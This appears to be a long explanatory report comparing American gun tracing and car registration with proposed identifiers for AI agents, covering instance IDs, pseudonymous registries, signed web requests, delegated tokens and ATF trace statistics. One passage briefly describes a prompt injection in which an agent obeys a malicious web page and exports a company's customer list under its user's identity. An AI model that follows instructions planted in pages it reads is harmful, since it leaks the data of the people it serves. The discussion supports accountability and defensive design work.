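# What gun tracing and vehicle registration teach about identifying AI agents

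## What does it mean to identify an AI agent, and why compare it with guns and cars?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending requests, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent also deals with third parties. For example, it fills in an airline's form instead of explaining to the user how to fill it in. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents also differ from ordinary software because they can adapt to instructions that leave out many details.

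Several governments and research groups now want AI agents to carry identifiers, marks that each pick out one agent as a number plate picks out one car. Estonia plans to give agents personal ID numbers so that people don't have to give a bot their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). China's first national standard for connecting agents includes "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Part of the urgency comes from the volume of automated traffic. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report by the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. The first figure includes every search crawler and script, so agents account for only some of that traffic.

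Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a flight and a hotel for under 900 euros. She is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A travel start-up set up the agent and runs it, so the start-up is the operator. (If she had installed the software on her own laptop, she would be both principal and operator.) The start-up rents its language model from an AI company, which is the provider. A company that hosts the agent is also called a provider. The airline and the hotel are counterparties, and so is any agent the hotel uses to handle bookings. Some of the literature uses other terms. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "user" for the person who gives the instructions and "deployer" for the company that runs the system and serves it to users.

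Now the agent spends 1,400 euros. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) starts from a case like this one. It adds two more, one in which an agent buys something its principal told it not to buy, and one in which an agent leaks confidential information during a legitimate task. Deciding who should bear the loss requires knowing who took part, what authority each party had and what each one did. Identifying the agent helps establish these facts, and it involves at least four separate steps.

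### Four questions that often run together

Identifying an agent means saying which agent it is, but "agent" can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The start-up's product is one piece of software, but on a busy afternoon the start-up may be running ten thousand copies for ten thousand customers. Engineers discussed this distinction at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, and according to Flanagan, existing standards have not always been precise about it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, choose to identify the running copy, which they call an instance and define roughly as one user and one history of interaction. They do so because two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their users gave them different instructions, an attacker has hijacked one of them, or one has malfunctioned.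 The identifier in their scheme is a unique string that refers to the instance. Someone can use the string to find the instance's attributes, such as the name of the company that runs it or its past incidents.

Anyone can copy an ID string, so the airline also needs authentication, a way to check that the agent is really the one the ID refers to. The same paper lists three attacks that a sound scheme has to withstand. An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the counterparty, make up an ID and claim that someone else created it, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent, much as a driver might put another car's plates on their own.

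Authorisation concerns what the agent may do, and it is largely independent of the other questions. As Flanagan observes, knowing which software is making a request does very little to establish whether the request should go through. The airline could know the traveller's name, for example, and have no idea whether she agreed to business class. Conversely, it could accept a digital token good for one fare of up to 900 euros without learning her name.

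The remaining question is attribution, or who answers for what the agent did. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compares a Pomeranian, whose owner you can sue if it bites you, with a wolf, which has no owner to sue. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that holding the user who sent the agent out responsible helps a supplier or customer only if they can find that user, since a lawsuit cannot start until someone knows where to serve the papers. Companies have to file a name and address for that purpose, but there is no such requirement for agents.

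An agent's name is a poor substitute for identifying it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a network break-in after which the logs show a visitor that gave its name as a numbered version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

That name points to Anthropic, but it doesn't show who sent the agent, which may have been acting for another company. Finding the person also doesn't settle how to divide the blame, which is a question for liability law. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that a link to a legal person can be useful even when that person is not fully to blame. For example, an employee, the manager who reviewed the agent's work and the firm that employs them both may each share the blame.

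People often give an agent their own password, which merges all four questions into one. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of NIST, the US standards agency, describes this habit. The airline then sees the woman herself and may be unable to tell that an agent is at work. It has authenticated the wrong party, the agent may do anything she may do, and whatever it does is attributed to her whether or not she approved it. An earlier NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings and adds another for auditing and non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that the person behind an act cannot later deny it. But the project starts with agents inside businesses and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.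 The airline has to deal with a stranger's agent, and the comparison with guns and cars is most useful for that case.

### The parts of an identification system

Any system that traces a thing to a person has five parts. The first is a mark, such as a string of characters or a number stamped into metal. The second is a binding, the recorded link between that mark and a responsible person. The third is a register that stores the bindings, in one database or in thousands of filing cabinets. The fourth is someone's duty to show the mark, or at least to leave it in place, and the fifth is someone's right to look it up.

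The binding between an agent and a person deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Chan, Wei and colleagues divide it into two steps, authenticating the person and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. If the authentication is careless, the second step can work correctly and still link the agent to a false name.

The law can place duties on either party to a transaction. Hadfield would require whoever deals with an AI agent to check that it is registered, just as employers must check that a new hire may legally work and banks must check that a company exists before opening an account for it. An airline that sold tickets to unregistered agents would then be breaking the law, and the state would not have to find every agent on its own.

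A binding need not be open for anyone to look up. An intermediary can hold the name and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. The agent would then carry a pseudonymous identifier, which doesn't reveal the name by itself but can be linked to it through a register.

### Before, during and after

An identifier can do its work at three different moments, and a system that does well at one may be useless at another.

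Someone can check an agent's registration before the agent acts. For example, an airline looks up the agent, finds a valid registration and sells the ticket. Hadfield also argues that if counterparties must check, the authority can in effect switch an agent off by revoking its registration, because nobody will then trade with it. This only works if the register is up to date and can be searched quickly.

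Someone can also read the mark without stopping the car or agent. Plate readers, cameras that automatically read number plates and store or check them, do this to cars all day. A website could record the identifier of every agent that visits. Errors can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Schneier (2026) discusses a writer whom police mistakenly identified, tracked and arrested based on data from Flock plate cameras. Reading the mark doesn't require keeping a record, though. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues compare real-time monitoring of agents to a message filter that deletes harmful content immediately and stores no chat logs.

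Someone can also find the mark after the event and work backwards, which is a trace. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical case in which a user sets an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents to do the calling. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, police follow the IDs from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues say police could probably find the user through internet addresses as well, so on a conservative reading the IDs only save time.

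### Two precedents

The American gun system works almost entirely after the event. Makers and importers mark each gun with a serial number, and dealers record who bought it and keep those records. "There is no national registry", a manager at the federal tracing centre told NBC Chicago. In 2012 Congress permanently barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the centre, from spending money to centralise dealers' records, according to an ATF report on tracing. Some large makers and wholesalers let the centre query their electronic records, but ATF can search these only by serial number, and the data stay with the company. A trace begins after police recover a gun and, if it succeeds, ends with the last known retail purchaser, who may have parted with the gun years before. ATF (2026) says it receives over 600,000 trace requests a year and acknowledges that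 not all of them give investigators a usable lead.

Cars differ from guns on nearly all of these points. The plate is on the outside, where any passer-by can read it, and the law requires drivers to keep it legible on public roads. Government agencies keep the registers, with a motor vehicle department in each American state and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency in Britain. American owners also have to renew their registration, in most states every year or two, which gives the agency regular chances to correct the record. Each vehicle also has a vehicle identification number (VIN), 17 characters that the maker assigns and that stay with the vehicle when its plates change. A buyer can check the VIN before paying, a camera can read the plate on the motorway, and a witness can note the plate down after a collision. The British register identifies the registered keeper, the person recorded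 as answerable for the vehicle, who may not be its driver or its owner. As with guns, investigators still have to question the person the record identifies.

### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers who work on agents have cited these precedents themselves. In 2024 Chan, Kolt and colleagues pointed to serial numbers on consumer products, which help with recalls and settling liability, and to the tail numbers that connect an aircraft to its maintenance history. The 2025 infrastructure paper cites number plates and vehicle registries as a model for tying agents to people. Hadfield lists car registration and the VIN among the existing regimes that make products visible to the state. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe an identifier, issued through a third-party registry, that would work "like a license plate." It would mean little on its own, but a counterparty could ask the registry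 to trace the agent to a legal person. A commenter beneath the NIST post, who is building a system to license agents exactly as states license automobiles, wrote, "We solved this problem 100 years ago."

The literature on AI agents uses license plates and gun serial numbers to illustrate that an identification scheme can exist, but it doesn't give figures for how often such a scheme finds the right person, how many people evade it or how much it burdens those who comply. Such figures are not yet available for agents, because most of the schemes are proposals and the case studies are largely hypothetical. In November 2026, NCCoE was still soliciting comments through the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST effort that grew out of the February paper. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended only limited experimentation.

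Intuition is a weak guide here because it supports opposite conclusions. It seems obvious that criminals will just file off the serial number, and just as obvious that people behave better when others can trace them. Both may be true to some degree, and legislators need to know how much. For guns and cars there is at least some data, because police forces, agencies and economists have spent decades counting traces, thefts, unregistered vehicles and missing serial numbers. The two systems also take opposite approaches to questions that any agent registry will have to settle: whether to scatter records or keep them in a central register, whether to hide the mark or make it visible, and whether to make a binding once or renew it. Guns and cars differ in many other ways, so a difference in results can suggest which choice mattered but can't prove it.

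The comparison is also limited because a gun or a car is one object in one place. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu note that an agent can split into versions, run as identical copies or merge with another agent. They want an ID protocol that would work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for those that exist for 20 years, but nothing in the record of guns or cars shows how to identify something that exists so briefly.

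## What identifiers have been proposed or built for AI agents?

An agent that runs for 20 milliseconds can have a number if a computer issues it automatically. In the earliest detailed designs, the company that runs the agents automatically numbers each copy as it starts, and everything that copy sends includes its number.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, leaves designers three decisions: which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier, who should be able to see it, and whether it should pick out one agent or only show that some agent took part. The kind of output matters because some identifiers are easy to remove, as image watermarks often are. A request to a website can carry the identifier in a header, one of the lines of technical information that precede the content. The paper also proposes an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the particular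 agent, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who hears of a financial scam could match the identifier on the payments to the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

### Numbering every running copy

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with two parts. All instances of a system share the first part, and each instance has its own second part. The deployer, which runs the system, issues a new instance number whenever a user opens a new chat.

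If a user reopens a saved conversation, the instance keeps its number, because anything that went wrong earlier may still matter. If a user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues the conversation from both, each branch gets its own number and a link to the original. Fine-tuning a system, or training it further on new data, changes the first half of the number because the system may now behave differently.

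For the attributes linked to an agent's ID, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The list does not include the user's name, which they think may be suitable only for government authorities to see. A shop that receives the ID can therefore find the deployer, but the deployer has to look up the account behind the instance.

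Websites can already block a misbehaving agent by cancelling its access token, a string of characters that lets a program use a service. But each token works at only one service. Suppose an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums with spam. Each forum can block the agent, but it then moves on to the next one. If every forum receives the same ID for the agent, they can all report that ID to the deployer, and a deployer who reads the reports can stop the agent everywhere.

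The links between parent and child agents are easy to break. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, and the new instance has no recorded ancestor. A user can also build an agent at home that combines answers from two companies' systems, without either company knowing it exists. A deployer could look for such tricks by comparing what a user types into different instances, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such invasive checks for high-stakes uses.

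The paper argues against making IDs compulsory everywhere. Governments or service providers could require them for large payments and for services that contact people, such as telephone lines. Elsewhere, a service might limit requests from agents without IDs but should still let them in. Agents that people run on their own machines have no deployer to issue an ID. For these, the paper leaves the practical details to later work but suggests something like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites.

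An ID that nobody forged can still list false attributes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate that is easy to get will appeal most to those who need to look respectable, and agent IDs that link to certificates could have the same problem.

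### A pseudonym with a registry behind it

Hadfield and colleagues describe the August 2026 workshop's design, which starts from the person. The twenty-five participants came from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. They were interested partly because of a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the attacking agents to OpenAI, but someone who covered their tracks might have been much harder to find.

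Under this design, an agent gets a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. In digital identity work, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same subject. An airline and a clinic that compared their records could not tell from the identifiers that they had dealt with the same agent.

To get a PPID, the agent must register with a third-party registry, name a principal and file a profile. The profile should include an "agent bill of materials", which lists the models the agent uses, the tests they went through and the provider. It should also give the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who approved that. Other fields depend on the business, and one might describe the agent's goal.

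The counterparty can then ignore identity, confirm that the PPID exists, or query parts of the profile. A café selling a sandwich would probably ignore identity, while a bank moving a large sum would probably query the profile. A neutral third party can hold sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it through due process of law if the agent causes harm.

The PPID is meant to hide the principal, but the principal's identity is a standard entry in the profile. The protection the pseudonym gives will depend on who may query that entry. If every large shop refuses to deal with an agent until it reveals its principal, the pseudonym protects very little.

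The scheme needs no new law or public body, so it is easier to start, but this also makes it easier to avoid. Counterparties may skip the check that Hadfield's own legal proposal would require, so a fraudster can look for shops that don't check. The scheme also sets no standard for how carefully a registry must verify the principal, though the whole trace depends on that verification.

### Signed web requests

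Signed requests are further along, because some companies already send them. Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by the name the program gives and by its internet address. Anyone can copy the name, and the address may not show whose program is calling, because it often belongs to a cloud company that rents computers to many customers.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a replacement known as Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has taken up their draft. It builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web messages. The sequence runs as follows:

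1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, in a file on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request. The signature must cover at least the website's name or the full address of the page. It also carries a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
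3. The request goes out with three extra headers. They hold the signature, a description of what it covers, and the web address that leads to the public key.
4. The website fetches the key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website can use the address as the agent's identifier. It can log it, block it or limit how many requests it will answer.

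The site and the agent's company don't need to have dealt with each other before. The company can also change its keys without losing its reputation, because the identifier is the web address, which stays the same.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key from that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission for its actions. The signature is closer to a haulage company's name on the side of a lorry than to a number plate, although it is hard for others to fake, because it has no register behind it. A company with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to make honest operators recognisable.

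The design also avoids naming people. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, since websites could then use it to track that person. This creates a problem when thousands of customers share one agent service. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that can identify only the intermediary, not the user. One answer is a hashed user ID, a scrambled string that stands for one account. A website can use it to act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), so the other customers aren't affected.

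Signing is optional. A website may reject an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but Meunier and Major warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none. The sender may be a person, an old program or an agent whose operator never set up a key. Even operators that have started signing still sign few of their requests. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, cites findings by the security company DataDome that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and that few of the agent's requests carried a signature.

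The company also can't cancel a stolen key quickly. It can delete the key from the published file, but websites keep accepting it until their saved copies of the file expire.

### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

Signed requests don't cover delegation, meaning who sent the agent and what it may do. Most work on delegation starts from OAuth, the system that lets an app read your calendar without having your password. You approve the app's request, a server issues the app an access token, and the app shows the token to the calendar service. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, pays particular attention to proposals to change OAuth because it is nearly two decades old and much of the internet depends on it.

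An agent that uses its principal's token causes the same confusion as one that uses their password. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and, following its instructions, exports a company's customer list at two in the morning. The log shows an ordinary export by an employee authorized to access the data.

RFC 8693, a January 2020 standard for exchanging tokens, lets an agent trade the user's token for a new one that identifies both the person who delegated the task and whoever is acting for them. A service that stores both identities can later tell the user's own actions from the agent's. In 2025 Tobin South and co-authors proposed a fuller version for agents, called authenticated delegation, which adds agent-specific credentials to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related system for signing in.

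Darinor, writing as a security practitioner, thinks most agent software still impersonates its user, and that nobody yet enforces the chain when one agent delegates to another. Another problem is that anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. Bormann (2026), in *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures*, describes a draft that would bind each token to a key, so a thief would need the key too. The draft uses the same message signatures as Web Bot Auth, so in principle one request could show both which company's software sent it and whose authority it carried.

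Delegated tokens have one advantage over the other designs because services already require them. An agent can't read a private calendar without one, for example. But this only works where people log in, and most web pages are open to anyone. A token also identifies the agent's user only as well as the account does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that some services identify users only by a pseudonym, so even a perfectly recorded delegation may lead to an account that anyone could have opened.

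### Registries, and the argument at the IETF

None of the designs already in use has a central register of agents. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes one, modelled on how internet domain names are managed. A governance authority would set the rules, and a single operator would keep the register. Competing companies, called registrars, would enrol agents and issue their credentials. Each agent would get a permanent number that carries no information and is never reassigned.

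Drake is mainly concerned that software can create identities at almost no cost, so someone who wants ten thousand agents with clean records can register ten thousand. At the two highest of his five trust levels, each identity therefore needs its own piece of hardware, such as a computer's security chip or a physical security key. Each device can support only one identity, so ten thousand identities would require ten thousand devices. Agents that run purely as software could still register, but only at the lowest level and with a label identifying them as software-only.

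Two features make the register less useful for holding anyone responsible. Drake allows for human operators but doesn't require them, so a trace might end at the agent itself. A vehicle register built this way would record every car in detail but let the keeper's name be left blank. The design also gives no one the power to revoke an agent's identity, so Hadfield's idea of stopping an agent by cancelling its registration wouldn't work, although a shop could still refuse to deal with the agent. Drake wants a permanent history that other services can use to judge an agent's behaviour, which is reasonable but doesn't by itself give an injured customer anyone to sue.

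Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, reject central registration. They argue that it suits email accounts but not programs that are copied and retired at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust each other. In their design, the agent's identifier comes from a cryptographic key, and a shared record such as a blockchain stores what others need to check it. They add a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour over time, and a time-limited delegation that ties the agent to a human.

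The behavioural measurements address a gap in the other schemes. An operator could register an agent, let it build up a good reputation, and then quietly replace the model with a malicious one while keeping the same valid identifier. Comparing the agent's behaviour with its earlier record might expose the swap. For tracing, though, the link to a person matters more, and Ramil and colleagues rely on whatever identity the person already has, which can be an ordinary login or another key. If the person made that key on their own laptop and never showed anyone a passport, the delegation can be traced only as far as the key.

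Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so Drake's proposal and the token draft have no official standing. The Web Bot Auth draft is further along because a working group has adopted it, but it can still change. The number of proposals is becoming a problem. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals for agent authorisation that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's has gone to the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. Another IETF group is working on an AI Identity Management System. Rijo reports that a separate coalition, whose members are unnamed, also plans to bring agent identity to the IETF.

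Work on tracing agents has started more slowly at the IETF than work on authorisation. In May, Kühlewind (2026) submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a session on how to follow what agents do and on whose behalf. The IETF declined it in July. A session was held in San Francisco in November, where the IETF chairs scheduled half an hour of open discussion on what a working group should cover and allowed no presentations of draft solutions. Speakers had use cases from ordinary users and from companies that manage cloud computing. Engineers were therefore still discussing the scope of the problem when websites had already begun to receive signed requests.

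Flanagan, who followed the November meetings, asks what information a website needs when an agent hands part of a job to a subagent. The website might need to identify the software making the request, whoever authorised the task or whoever will pay if it goes wrong. Each requires a different record, and a website seldom needs all three. Flanagan also worries that the information agents exchange to establish trust could let companies link one person's activities across many sites.

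### What governments have drafted

China's "digital ID cards" for agents are voluntary. They belong to the GB/Z 185-2026 standards, and China uses the prefix GB/Z for technical guidance, GB for mandatory national standards and GB/T for recommended ones. A company that ignores this guidance breaks no law, unless a regulator or a contract separately requires it to comply. The guidance can still matter a great deal if the largest platforms adopt it and refuse to connect agents that don't follow it.

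Estonia's plan for agent codes starts with a person who has a state-backed digital identity, which solves the problem of anonymous principals better than any of the technical drafts. But Estonia's draft has since been narrowed to one agent per person. Such a code would identify somebody's authorised assistant, much as the British vehicle register identifies a keeper, but it would not show which of several running copies did something. Someone who used one agent for tax and another for shopping would presumably have to choose which one got the code.

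In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a draft, so it imposes no duties, and NIST's project is still at the comment stage. The European Union's AI Act is binding. *IDs for AI Systems* notes that its Article 50 can require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but that they may still not know which system it is or who sent it.

### Tracing a fraudulent order

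Suppose an agent orders six laptops from an online shop and pays with a stolen card number. Two weeks later the cardholder disputes the payment. The laptops are gone, and the shop wants to know who sent the agent.

Under the workshop's design, the trace depends on what the shop did at checkout. Suppose the shop asks for a PPID on any order above 2,000 euros, confirms with the registry that the identifier exists, and saves it with the order. After the dispute, the shop gives the identifier to the registry, which finds the agent's record. The principal's name is in escrow, so the shop or the police must go through a legal process before the escrow holder releases it.

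The agent's profile may also help explain what happened. If it shows that the principal authorised grocery orders of up to 200 euros, the laptops fell far outside the agent's authority. Someone may have hijacked the agent, and the principal might be another victim. If the profile shows no such limit, investigators have more reason to question the principal.

Suppose the same agent cheated ten shops. Because the identifiers are pairwise, each shop holds a different one, and the shops can't discover the pattern by comparing identifiers. Only the registry can see that all ten identifiers belong to the same principal. It would need permission to look for such patterns, and someone would have to decide when to grant it.

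Signed requests produce a longer trace. The order arrives with a signature from a company that sells shopping agents. The shop fetches the company's public key, verifies the signature and logs the company's web address. After the dispute, the shop writes to the company. If the request carried a hashed user ID, the company can probably match it to an account. If not, it has to search its own logs, if it kept any, for a laptop order to that shop at that time. The protocol doesn't require the company to answer, so the police may need a warrant. If the fraudster set up the web address himself the week before, the shop has no independent company to ask.

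The company could also dispute the evidence. Under the minimum rules, a signature may cover only the shop's name and the address of the key. Anyone who intercepted such a request could reuse its signature to place a different order at the same shop until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which is still long enough to place another order. The signature would prove that the company's software sent a particular order only if it also covered a digest, a short code computed from the order's contents. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A shop that expects disputes should require the digest and save the public key, since the company may have replaced its published key by the time anyone investigates.

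This second trace is much like an American gun trace, which ends in a private company's files. The PPID trace is more like looking up a car in a vehicle register. It is shorter, but it requires a registry that many principals join and many shops consult, whereas a shop can start checking signatures on its own.

| Design | What it identifies | Who makes the binding | Who can find a person | Compulsory? | If the agent shows nothing |
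|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | One running copy | The deployer | The deployer, from its account records | No, though services could require them for large payments or calls to people | It keeps access, perhaps with limits |
| PPID (Hadfield and colleagues) | An agent with a principal | A third-party registry | The registry or escrow holder, after legal process | No | The counterparty decides |
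| Signed requests (Meunier and Major) | The holder of a key at a web address | The agent's company, by publishing the key | That company, if it kept records | No | The website decides and may ask for a signature |
| Delegated tokens (Darinor) | A user and the agent acting for them | The server that issues the token | The issuer, if it knows who holds the account | Only where a service requires a login | It can't reach the protected account |
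| Hardware-backed registry (Drake) | A lasting agent identity | A registrar | Possibly no one, since a human operator is optional | No | The counterparty decides |
| Decentralised IDs (Ramil and colleagues) | An agent, its model and its behaviour | The human who delegates, using a key | Whoever can identify the human behind the existing login or key | No | The counterparty decides |

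## How do gun traces and plate look-ups work, and how often do they reach the person responsible?

A shop that traces a signed request ends up writing to a private company, which may not have kept its logs. American gun tracing also relies on private companies' records, but the Gun Control Act of 1968 requires every licensed gun business to record where each gun came from and who received it, and to keep those records.

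### From a recovered pistol to a name

Suppose police in Ohio find a 9mm pistol under a car seat and want to know how it got there. They send a description to the National Tracing Center in Martinsburg, West Virginia, which does all the crime gun tracing in the United States. By 2021, about 91% of requests came through its website, eTrace, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Overview* (2023).

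The serial number isn't enough by itself, because two makers can use the same one. The police also have to name the maker, and they should give the model, the calibre and, for a foreign gun, the importer. ATF estimates that police misidentify about 30% of the guns in their requests, although the centre's staff can correct most of these errors.

The staff then look for a short cut. Dealers have to tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. If the Ohio pistol was part of such a sale, the centre may already have the buyer's name. The centre used these reports to complete about 7% of requests in 2021. It also checks whether anyone has traced the same gun before, or whether a dealer has reported it stolen.

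If nothing matches, the staff follow the gun forward from the factory. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how an analyst calls the maker to ask which distributor received the gun. The analyst then calls the distributor, who names a shop. The shop finds Form 4473, which the buyer filled in at the counter, and the centre passes the buyer's details to the police. Each business has 24 hours to answer.

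Each record in this chain identifies only the next holder, so a trace normally stops at the first retail buyer. If that buyer sells the pistol to a neighbour, federal law doesn't require either of them to write anything down. If the buyer sells it to a pawnbroker, the pawnbroker must record the purchase and any later sale. But the records that start at the factory don't lead to the pawnbroker, so an analyst who follows them will still reach only the first buyer.

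ATF has partly closed this second gap by collecting descriptions of used guns, but not the owners' names, from some dealers. When a recovered gun matches one of these descriptions, the centre can directly ask the dealer who took it in who bought it next. One such programme helped complete nearly 6% of requests in 2021. To follow a gun beyond the last dealer, police have to ask the buyer what happened to it, then ask whoever the buyer names, and so on for as long as people answer.

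Traces take longer than the 24-hour rule suggests. The average trace took 16.1 days in 2021 and the median was 10.1, up from 5.0 and 2.8 days in 2012. ATF mainly blames flat staffing and outdated technology. The tracing centre had 418 staff in 2004 and 356 in 2021, when each handled about two and a half times as many traces as in 2004. Traces may have become faster since. ATF's web page *National Tracing Center*, last reviewed in September 2024, gives an average of seven to ten days for routine traces. Police can mark a request as urgent. Everytown Research & Policy's *Understanding Crime Gun Tracing to Prevent Gun Violence* (2025) gives the example of a mass shooting, where the buyer's name may help to identify the attacker and show whether more attacks are coming.

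Many traces fail because the description of the gun is invalid or inadequate. This was the reason for 48,164 of the 88,602 requests that the centre could not complete in 2021. Another 20,817 were duplicates, 18,288 concerned guns made before the 1968 Act, and the police withdrew the rest.

### When the dealer has closed

Gun shops often close, and a trace that relied on shops alone would fail when they did. The 1968 Act therefore requires a business that closes without a successor to send its records to ATF within 30 days. ATF used these records to complete 587,636 of the 1,276,796 requests that the centre received in 2022 and 2023, or 46%, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. In 2007 the share was over 63%.

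The centre scans the paper and stores it as images. It doesn't use software to turn the images into searchable text, because Congress has barred it from building anything like a national register. If a dealer hands over electronic records on a hard drive, staff convert those into unsearchable images too. GAO found that analysts search an index by the dealer's licence number or the gun's description to find the right batch, then look through the images by eye.

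GAO counted about 297 million images in May 2016. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) reports that there were around 1.3 billion by June 2025, and that the centre was receiving 6.8 million more records a month. Some records wait a long time to be scanned, and at the end of 2021 the backlog was about 47 million pages.

ATF currently keeps closed dealers' records forever, and working dealers must keep theirs until they close. A proposal published in May 2026 would let both destroy most records after 20 or 30 years. Makers could also destroy their records of where each gun went, which would remove the first step in a trace.

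ATF argues that old records are becoming less useful. About 27% of successful traces needed a record more than 20 years old in fiscal year 2014, but only 11% did by 2024. An old gun has also had more time to pass through private sales, so its first buyer is less likely to know where it went. Parsons (2026), writing for the gun-control group Everytown in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, replies that a low percentage can still mean many cases, and that more than 50,000 traces relied on records over 20 years old in 2025.

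Both sets of figures are right, but Parsons has the stronger argument. The share fell mainly because the total number of successful traces more than doubled. Between 2014 and 2024, the number that used records over 20 years old fell only from 56,620 to 49,920, and the number that used records over 30 years old rose from 23,758 to 29,377. A 30-year limit would therefore prevent fewer traces than a 20-year one, but still tens of thousands a year. These counts don't measure how useful the traces are to the police, and ATF is surely right that a buyer from 1994 is usually a weaker lead than a buyer from last year.

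### How many traces reach a buyer, and how many reach the right person

ATF publishes several success rates for gun traces, which measure different things. For the highest, 84% in 2021, ATF counted a trace as complete once the centre had confirmed the maker or importer, even if it never found a buyer. GAO found that ATF used the term even more loosely in 2015, when it called nearly every request completed. Only about 68% of those requests had led to a retail dealer or a buyer.

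Of the 515,121 crime guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023 and submitted for tracing, the centre traced 411,207, or 79.8%, to a purchaser, up from 74.7% in 2017. The rate appears lower when all requests are counted, including those from abroad. ATF's *Fact Sheet* reports nearly 655,000 requests for fiscal year 2025, and the retention proposal reports 477,401 successful traces for the same year, or about 73%.

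Roughly four in five traces identify a purchaser, but in most of those cases police found the gun with someone else or had no record of who had it. For 2022 and 2023 combined, ATF compared the purchaser with the possessor, the person police recorded as having the gun when they recovered it. They were the same person for 12.8% of the guns traced to a purchaser and different people for 55.8%. Police had no known possessor for the other 31.4%.

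The share of traced guns that led to a buyer who was also the recorded possessor is a product of two rates:

824,823 / 1,036,680 × 105,956 / 824,823 = 0.796 × 0.128 ≈ 0.102

That is about 10%. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives the following picture.

| Result for crime guns recovered and traced in 2022–2023 | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer found, and the buyer had the gun | 105,956 | 10% |
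| Buyer found, but someone else had the gun | 460,173 | 44% |
| Buyer found, possessor unknown | 258,694 | 25% |
| No buyer found | 211,857 | 20% |

The 10% is a minimum, because some of the unknown possessors must have been the buyers. If the unknown cases split the same way as the known ones, the figure would be about 15%. If every unknown possessor were the buyer, it would still be only 35%. The possessor also may not have fired the gun, or committed any crime with it.

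In that 10% of cases, the police had already recorded who had the gun, so the trace only confirmed where he got it. In the other two groups where the trace found a buyer, it gave the police a new name. In a quarter of all cases, that buyer was the first person the police could connect with the gun.

### Why the wrong person can still be a lead

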